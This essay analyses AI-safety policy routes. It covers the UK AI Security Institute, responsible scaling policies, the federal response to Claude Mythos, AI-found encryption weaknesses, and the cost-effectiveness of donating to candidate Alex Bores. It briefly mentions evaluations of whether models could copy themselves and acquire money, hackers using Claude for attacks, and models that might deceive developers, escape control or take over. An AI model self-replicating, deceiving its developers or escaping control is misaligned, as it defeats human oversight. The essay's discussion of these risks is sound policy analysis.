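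Labour kept the institute when it won the 2024 election. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus from subjects such as bias towards crime and national security. Its survival is some evidence that technical capacity inside government outlasts elections, but neither main party opposed the institute, so the election did little to test this. Parliament has never given it a legal basis of its own, so a future minister could close it about as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

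The institute's experience also shows that good evidence can achieve little without political will. Labour had the institute's findings the whole time it left its manifesto pledge unkept, and ministers acted only after the AI incidents of 2026.

### From company promises to legal duties

The duty to publish a safety framework, now part of both state laws, began as a proposal from outside evaluators. In early 2023 the small nonprofit ARC Evals, now METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves to other computers and acquire money. Neither model could, but the tests raised the question of what a company should do when a model eventually can.

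That September, ARC Evals proposed that companies answer this in advance through what it called responsible scaling policies. Such a policy has three parts:

1. It names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon.
2. It says how the company will test for that ability, and how often.
3. It lists the protections the company must have in place before it trains or releases a model with that ability.

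Anthropic published the first policy of this kind the same month, after getting advice from ARC Evals. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. When California's legislators wrote SB 53, they could require large developers to do what most had already agreed to do.

This probably made the law easier to pass. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, and companies could hardly call a duty unworkable when they were already carrying it out. But the frameworks may also have limited what legislators asked for, because a law based on practices that companies helped design is likely to suit those companies. SB 53 makes developers say whether they used outside evaluators, without requiring them to use any. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

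California might have passed a disclosure law without ARC Evals. SB 1047 would also have required safety plans, and its sponsors had their own technical advisers. But by early 2024 those advisers could read frameworks that companies were already using, so it is difficult to separate their influence from that of ARC Evals.

### What Washington did after Mythos

Technical findings can also reach officials as news. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The federal response began that day:

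- **7 April:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of them were already in Washington for another meeting.
- **17 April:** Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei, although the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos themselves (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).
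- **Early May:** The White House was considering an order that would require testing and approval before release. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said companies might have to prove new models safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to an article that Encode posted.
- **21 May:** Trump rejected a milder draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns (BGR (2026)).
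- **2 June:** He signed Executive Order 14409.

The rejected draft would reportedly have asked developers to give the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The final order reduced this to 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump reportedly worried that the draft would hold back American companies competing with Chinese ones. The White House went from mandatory approval to a shorter voluntary review in about a month.

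Still, Trump had opposed almost any federal role in AI safety, and he accepted this one 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. No campaign had persuaded him to accept as much. Mythos is the best explanation for the timing, since the order is mostly about the cyberattacks that such models make easier.

The follow-up was less impressive. In late August the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September the White House had still not published the framework it had finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AI companies had a series of alarming failures that month, and Trump responded with the voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of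 accelerating ambition*, describes the one-page document as formally approving industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

### The encryption findings of December 2026

In the months before December, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered that unreleased models could find mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and both companies privately told the US government. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods that should withstand future quantum computers. Eight large technology companies and British and Australian agencies supported the call, according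 to Kovacs (2026), *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Much of this would have happened anyway, only more slowly. The NSA published quantum-resistant requirements for these networks in September 2022 (NSA, 2022) and wanted the change finished by 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant encryption by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption, and everything else by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA's call in December also came a few weeks before an existing deadline on 1 January (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

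The companies' plans changed more clearly. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that both would finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later (Anthropic, 2026). According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked their cooperation to the promises in the September accord. But researchers who find weaknesses in encryption often warn the people affected before they publish, so the companies might have told the government even without the accord.

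Officials could act within weeks because cryptographers had spent years developing methods that resist attacks by quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for these methods in 2016, chose the first four in 2022, and issued finished standards in 2024. The cryptographers were worried about quantum computers, but their work turned out to protect against AI's discoveries too. Without it, the NSA could have warned everyone but would have had much less to offer them. This is the best example in AI policy of the early preparation that Kingdon's theory recommends.

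The official response still had gaps. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST, which is responsible for civilian encryption standards, published a single statement that named no algorithms and gave no technical details. A hospital IT manager would have learned little from it about what to replace first.

The government also treated the findings as a problem with encryption. By 5 December it had announced no new duties for the companies whose models had made the discoveries. If the next finding is that a model can escape its developer's control, officials will have no finished standard to recommend.

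### Whether events move governments more than campaigns

Mythos led to government action faster than any lobbying campaign for AI safety in Washington. But findings that led to action are easier to remember than those that didn't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing most of the work. That report didn't stop Trump from signing his order against state AI laws four weeks later.

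Mythos may have had more effect because it threatened banks, which gave the Treasury secretary a reason to get involved. Agencies also wanted to use the model, so they had to deal with the company that built it. A warning that future models might deceive their developers gives officials neither of these reasons to act. The response to findings about cyberattacks is therefore a poor guide to how governments will respond to evidence of other dangers.

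Campaigns can also do a lot to shape how a government responds to an event. After Mythos, a few people with access to Trump apparently got a 90-day review cut to 30 days. An equally well-connected group that wanted to keep the 90-day review might have succeeded, but only in those few weeks. Lobbyists who want to influence the response to an event therefore need to know the right officials before it happens.

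The larger problem for donors is that Anthropic and OpenAI made these discoveries with models and computing power that no charity could afford. A donation to a research group would probably not have produced the Mythos finding or led to it sooner. It could pay for independent tests that make officials more confident in such a finding, or for research on how they should respond. Donors therefore can't infer much about the value of an extra $1 million for outside research from the strong effect of Mythos on Trump.

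### How well the objections to research hold up

The most common objection, that research creates no will to act, is true of policy designs but not always of demonstrations of danger. Trump knew what the 10²⁶ threshold was for when he revoked it, and Labour had an institute full of experts when it let its pledge lapse. But Mythos did create the will to act in an administration that had shown no interest in reviewing models before release. Such demonstrations work best on officials who already have a duty to deal with the danger, such as a Treasury secretary worried about banks.

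Research has not been especially slow, at least when it worked:

| Idea | Early proposal | Government action | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10²⁶ | July 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 | 3 months |
| Government testing of AI systems | August 2021 | British institute, November 2023 | 2 years 3 months |
| Published safety frameworks | September 2023 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 2 years 4 months |

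These examples are all successes, however. There must be hundreds of AI policy papers from the same years that no official ever used, though nobody has counted them. A donor choosing a project in 2021 could not have known which idea a prime minister would want two years later.

The most serious problem in comparing research with elections is that credit is hard to assign. Donors know who won an election, even if they can't tell whether their money helped. But people who followed the 2023 order closely still disagree about whether RAND led the drafting or sent in a few suggestions. If the White House's drafts become public, historians could check which clauses changed after RAND's advice arrived, but they would still have to guess what Biden's staff would have written without it.

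## Estimates of cost-effectiveness across the routes

One of the few detailed estimates of the cost-effectiveness of political giving for AI safety concerns a single candidate, Alex Bores. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who was setting up a group to rank political donations, urged people worried about AI to give to Bores. Neyman also published the calculation behind this advice, which estimates how much it costs to raise Bores's chance of winning and how much good Bores would do in Congress.

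### The price of a better chance of winning

Only the Democratic primary mattered, because the district is so safe for the party. Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote in it and gave Bores a 20 per cent chance. The calculation goes like this:

1. The campaign can gain one more vote for $300, so 1,000 votes cost $300,000.
2. Bores has a 1.6 per cent chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes. Spending $300,000 therefore raises his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or one point for about $190,000.
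3. Money given on the day he announces is worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, because a strong start attracts endorsements. That cuts the price to $75,000.
4. If Bores raises more, his opponents will spend more, which makes donations 10 per cent less effective. The final price is about $85,000 a point.

The 1.6 per cent estimate depends on a guess about how the votes would split. In the simplest version, the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so it has a 1 in 30 chance of being less than one point. Bores has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two of such a race and, if he is, an even chance of losing. Multiplying these gives 1 in 90, or 1.1 per cent. A slightly more elaborate model gave 1.45 per cent, which rises to 1.6 per cent because 1,000 votes are a little more than 1 per cent of 90,000.

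Donors could give another $3,500 for the general election. Bores would have to return this money if he lost the primary, but it still counted towards his first fundraising total. Neyman thought that, for each dollar a donor could expect not to get back, this donation was more than twice as valuable as the first $3,500.

### From a seat in Congress to lower risk

Neyman's second step estimates how much Bores would reduce existential risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct or suffers some other permanent catastrophe. It multiplies four numbers:

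- The risk differs by 5 percentage points depending on whether the US government makes wise decisions about AI.
- Congress accounts for 10 per cent of the importance of those decisions.
- Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI.
- He would do as much good again outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary, so the total doubles.

The result is 5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

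An $85,000 donation raises Bores's chance of winning by 1 in 100, so it reduces existential risk by 1 in 500,000. The legal maximum of $7,000 reduces it by about 1 in 6 million. At this rate, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points costs about $4.25 million. One reader who combined the two steps this way compared the result with a threshold of $100 million for a good investment, which is more than 20 times as high.

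Almost any spending on AI risk looks worthwhile if reducing the risk is valued highly enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. At that rate, avoiding a 0.01 per cent risk would be worth $340 billion to 340 million Americans. Donating to Bores could be 80,000 times less effective than Neyman thought and still pass this test, and most lobbying and research could pass it too. Donors need to know which of these options is best, and the details of the model matter for that comparison.

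### Which numbers are guesses

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 90,000 | Earlier primaries in the district |
| Cost of a vote | $300 | Figures that experts mention casually, tripled for New York |
| Chance of a narrow loss | 1.6% | A model that uses guessed vote shares |
| Bonus for launch-day money | 2.5 times | Opinions of political operatives |
| Loss from opponents' response | 10% | A guess about one super PAC |
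| Effect of wise government on risk | 5 points | Personal judgement |
| Congress's share | 10% | Personal judgement |
| Improvement from Bores | 2% | Personal judgement |
| Good done outside Congress | Doubles the total | Personal judgement |

Only the turnout figure comes directly from data. Neyman acknowledged this and admitted to having no good source for the cost of a vote. That openness is useful because other people can change the numbers. Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, complained that advocates of electoral politics often took their figures from poorly documented models.

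The 2 per cent is the hardest input to defend. Neyman thought electing Bores might bring AI safety an extra $50 million a year in federal money, because a determined representative can sometimes get an item into a huge spending bill. That is at least five times what Congress gave the whole federal AI safety institute in 2024, and few first-term members have that much influence over the budget.

The doubling also assumes a lot about Bores's later career. Neyman gave Bores, if elected, about a 6 per cent chance of later becoming a cabinet-level official, a governor or president. If those jobs account for all the good he would do outside Congress, one of them would have to be worth about 16 times as much as his work in Congress. That is plausible for a president but less so for a governor.

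One reader doubted that Bores would be better than an average Democrat, because Bores had described safety as good for innovation and might oppose a ban on frontier development. These concerns seem unlikely to outweigh his work on the RAISE Act, but electing him could have close to zero value for a donor who thinks only a ban would help.

### What an independent check found

Another forum member recalculated the first step using ranges instead of single numbers, and found a 50 per cent chance that the true price of a percentage point was between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's range for launch day was narrower, at $40,000 to $170,000.

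Most of this uncertainty was about the cost of a vote. A 15-minute literature search had turned up an estimate of $145 per vote from elections in the 1990s and a leaflet trial that implied an implausibly low cost. The checker thought spending another five to ten hours on this question would improve the model more than anything else.

The checker also thought that 10 per cent was too small an allowance for opponents' spending, but kept it for lack of a better number. Super PACs can advertise for or against particular candidates, and they did so heavily in this race. The 10 per cent figure was based partly on the mistaken belief that they cannot, which would make their money less useful, so the allowance should probably have been larger.

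The outside checker looked only at the election. They did not estimate how a win for Bores would change AI laws, or how those laws would reduce the risk, and acknowledged that this was what donors really needed to know. The estimate of those later effects therefore remains one person's judgement.

### How Neyman ranked the alternatives

In the October model, $8.5 million buys as much as electing Bores outright, though no campaign could actually buy certainty. Neyman compared this with other uses of the same money:

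| Alternative | Neyman's view |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Much worse, because rich funders already support the best projects |
| Training people for careers in AI governance | $500,000 to $1 million per extra career, so about ten careers, which are probably worth much less than Bores |
| Building relationships with sitting members of Congress | The next best option, but two to three times worse |
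| Other candidates at the time | Two to ten times worse |

Neyman called the estimated price of a career a wild guess. It assumes that a little over 10 per cent of the people on a training programme enter a career they would not otherwise have had. The comparison with lobbying matters more here. Neyman strongly favoured one candidate, yet rated supporting him only two to three times better than getting to know sitting members. Errors in either step of the estimate could easily reverse that ranking.

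Two days later Scott Wiener entered his own race, and Neyman estimated that a donation to him that day was 75 per cent as valuable as a launch-day donation to Bores. Most of that value came from raising Wiener's chance of winning. But 11 of the 75 points came from showing that AI safety donors would support a legislator who had fought hard for their bills, so the estimate included some value from encouraging politicians already in office.

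In December Neyman made the larger claim that donations to Bores that month were about 25 times better than donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports AI safety work. For donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover, Neyman put the advantage at about 10 times. Neyman thought there was a 75 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover and, if it was avoided, a 20 per cent chance that the future would go extremely well. Raising the second chance by one percentage point is therefore worth almost four times as much as raising the first by the same amount (0.75 against 0.20), and honest, competent politicians might help with both.

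Neyman did not publish a calculation for either multiple. Both multiples also leave out the tax deduction for gifts to charity. For a donor whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, the multiple of 25 falls to about 16, and the multiple of 10 falls to 6.5.

*Coming around to political donations* (2026) gives the best argument for an advantage of this kind, which is that the legal limits on charities and billionaires leave a gap that ordinary donors can fill. This is true of money that candidates control, but super PACs can pay for many of the same adverts, as they did in Bores's case.

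### The revision in April 2026

Two months before the primary, Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 per cent in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). He estimated that a $3,500 donation would now bring Bores about five votes ($700 each) and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. One percentage point therefore cost slightly less than $350,000, about four times as much as on launch day.

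The change has three parts:

- The bonus for launch-day money no longer applied. Without it, the October price would have been about $210,000.
- Other groups were spending so much that each dollar achieved less. Neyman multiplied the price by 2.5 for this, which brings it to $525,000.
- The race had stayed close, so a narrow loss was more likely. Dividing by 1.5 brings the price back to $350,000.

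Neyman's update also put a higher value on a win, because a victory for Bores would make Leading the Future's threats to other politicians less credible. National coverage had made Bores better known too, so other Democrats might follow his lead on AI. The update doesn't quantify these benefits, so we can't tell whether they made up for the higher price.

An hour of volunteering could gain more votes than donating an hour's pay. Neyman guessed that a volunteer who phoned strangers or knocked on doors would gain a vote every 5 to 10 hours. At $700 a vote, that makes an hour worth $70 to $140. Talking to friends who lived in the district might gain a vote an hour, which would make the hour worth $700, more than most donors earn in that time. But most volunteers would soon run out of such friends.

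### The same model with less favourable numbers

By the end of the race, several of the October assumptions looked too generous. The calculation changes a lot with three adjustments.

In April, Neyman put the cost of a vote at $700. This is higher than the estimates from studies of television advertising, but those studies did not cover a primary with this much money in it.

**Outside spending may cancel half the value of a donation.** Neyman had guessed that if Leading the Future joined the race because of Bores's fundraising, it would spend about $2 million. According to Rogelberg, it spent $8 million against him, and Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Micah Lasher. The estimate of half is a guess because nobody knows how much of this spending Bores's fundraising provoked.

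**Bores's rival, Lasher, also supports AI safety laws.** The October model does not subtract what Lasher would do in the same seat. On the invented scale used earlier, Bores is worth 100, Lasher 70 and an uninterested member 20. A Bores win is therefore worth 80 if the alternative is an uninterested member, but 30, or three-eighths as much, if the alternative is Lasher.

| Each row adds one change | Cost of one point of winning | Cost of reducing existential risk by 0.01 points |
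|---|---|---|
| Neyman's launch-day estimate | $85,000 | $4.25 million |
| A vote costs $700 | $194,000 | $9.7 million |
| Outside spending cancels half | $350,000 | $17.5 million |
| The rival supports similar laws | $350,000 | $47 million |

The final price is about 11 times Neyman's. If donations to the Long-Term Future Fund are as good as he thought, the 25-fold advantage shrinks to about twofold, and the 10-fold advantage disappears. Building relationships with sitting members would go from two or three times worse than donating to Bores to roughly four or five times better. But the estimates for those alternatives have not had the same scrutiny and may be just as optimistic.

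The final price depends most on the value assigned to Lasher. It would be $28 million if he were worth 50 and $140 million if he were worth 90. Donors could have asked him about his views on AI in October, which would have cost far less than improving the estimate of what a vote costs.

The allowance for outside spending might be wrong in the other direction. Neyman and Nathan Calvin (quoted in Axios) both thought the attacks had helped Bores. If they were right, provoking more attacks did no harm, and the final price would be about $23 million, with no deduction for opposing money. The calculation also leaves out the effect on other politicians, which might have been the best reason to support Bores once Leading the Future had made him its main target.

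### What one loss can tell donors

Bores lost by four points. Neyman had given him a 20 to 30 per cent chance of winning, and Rogelberg also says Lasher was the favourite. One race cannot show whether Neyman's forecast was accurate, because that depends on how often candidates like Bores win.

Suppose a sceptic had given Bores a 5 per cent chance of winning. His loss was only somewhat more likely on the sceptic's forecast (95 per cent) than on Neyman's (70 per cent). Someone who found the two forecasts equally credible before the primary should now give Neyman's a 42 per cent chance of being the right one, down from 50 per cent.

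After Carrick Flynn's defeat, a participant in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022) likewise warned against changing one's mind because of a single, very uncertain result. That is sound advice about any one race, but donors who follow it after every loss will not learn from their losses. They could learn more if groups like Neyman's published a forecast for each candidate they recommend and compared the forecasts with the results after a few elections.

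### Careers that a donation can close

Donations to federal candidates are public, and some employers check them. Trump's officials asked career staff at the White House National Security Council about their political contributions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that background checks on applicants for administration jobs included their donations. A researcher who gives to a Democrat may therefore lose the chance to work on AI in government.

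The career risk of donating depends on the job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* distinguishes the roughly 4,000 political appointees from the 2.4 million civil servants, whom the government may not legally select by party. It describes a person who lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. For the civil service, it estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20 per cent harder to get a job. The story and the estimate both come from conversations with people in the field.

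Neyman turned this into a rule for a $7,000 donation. Let *p* be the probability that the donor will want a federal job, and *r* the good they would do in it as a fraction of the good done by electing Bores. The reasoning is as follows:

1. On launch day, $7,000 raises Bores's chance of winning by about 0.07 percentage points. A donor who also gives to similar candidates later gets about three times the benefit, or 0.2 points.
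2. There is a 50 per cent chance that a future administration will discriminate against such donors, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then reject a technical researcher because of the donation. Together these make 10 per cent.
3. The expected loss is 10% × *p* × *r*, so the donation is worthwhile if *p* × *r* is below 2 per cent.

For people who work on AI governance, Neyman doubled the chance of rejection, which halves the threshold to 1 per cent. Suppose a technical researcher has a 10 per cent chance of wanting a federal job and would do 3 per cent as much good as Bores. Multiplying the two gives 0.3 per cent, so the researcher should give. A governance researcher with a 50 per cent chance and the same 3 per cent gets 1.5 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent threshold, and should not give. People who have already given a lot to Democrats have less to lose.

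The rule depends on how much it costs to help Bores win. With the less favourable numbers above, the thresholds fall to about 0.2 per cent for technical researchers and 0.1 per cent for governance researchers. At those thresholds, the decision would be close even for a typical technical researcher, whom Neyman put at 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and most people planning a career in AI policy should not donate.

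Small political donations are the worst choice for anyone who might want a career in AI policy. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* reports that people have ruled themselves out of AI policy positions with gifts of less than $10. A gift that small appears in the same public records as a large one but does almost nothing for the candidate.

*Considerations around career costs of political donations* also offers a quiz for technical people who are unsure. A security clearance adds 4 points and willingness to work for Trump adds 3, while any past gift to a Democrat subtracts at least 1. A score of 11 or more means the person should avoid giving to Democrats. The points are arbitrary, but the quiz makes people consider whether they would take a government job.

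### Comparable estimates for lobbying and research

Published estimates for lobbying and research are scarcer and weaker than Neyman's. The closest equivalent for lobbying comes from ControlAI, which wants an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026), it estimates that $50 million a year would give it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving this within a few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30 per cent.

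The post describes these probabilities as "produced mostly by gut feeling". Two of its authors guessed separately and reached similar numbers, which is weak confirmation because both work for the group. A reader asked why the higher figure was 30 per cent rather than 3 or 0.003, and ControlAI later changed the title. One condition it considered is that the issue becomes one of the ten most important in the United States and two or three other major countries. AI ranked 29th in the survey Rogelberg cited.

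Even by ControlAI's numbers, extra money soon buys less. The first $50 million a year adds 10 percentage points, or one for every $5 million, while the next $450 million adds 20, or one for every $22.5 million.

Comparing this with Neyman's estimate requires very strong assumptions. Suppose ControlAI spends $50 million a year for five years, and a ban would reduce existential risk by 5 percentage points, which is Neyman's figure for the difference between wise and unwise government. With a 10 per cent chance of a ban, the $250 million reduces the risk by an expected 0.5 points, at a cost of $5 million for each 0.01 points. That is close to Neyman's first estimate for Bores. If the chance of a ban is 1 per cent, the cost rises to $50 million, close to the recalculated estimate. Which of the two is more cost-effective therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

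Lobbying could also do harm. Some readers of ControlAI's post argued that early warnings about AI had encouraged the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warning governments might start an arms race. ControlAI replied that informed democracies should be more cautious than entrepreneurs. It did not reduce its 10 per cent estimate to account for this risk.

In an October 2025 comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, wrote that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed "5x as impactful as the best c4s", meaning advocacy groups. He gave no calculation, and others can't check which candidates or groups he had in mind.

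There is even less evidence on the cost-effectiveness of research. Neyman's price for a governance career measures what it costs to produce a researcher or official, but not what that person then changes. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American AI safety and concludes that the field should do more advocacy. This ratio suggests where people are scarce, but one more advocate could still achieve less than one more researcher if the advocates have no workable proposal to offer.

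Better estimates will probably have to measure intermediate results rather than the final effect on existential risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends this approach and rates randomised trials of the final effect as "Impossible". For example, a lobbying group could predict how many legislators will sponsor its bill next year, and a research group could predict whether an agency will adopt its test. Before giving again, donors could compare each group's predictions with what happened.
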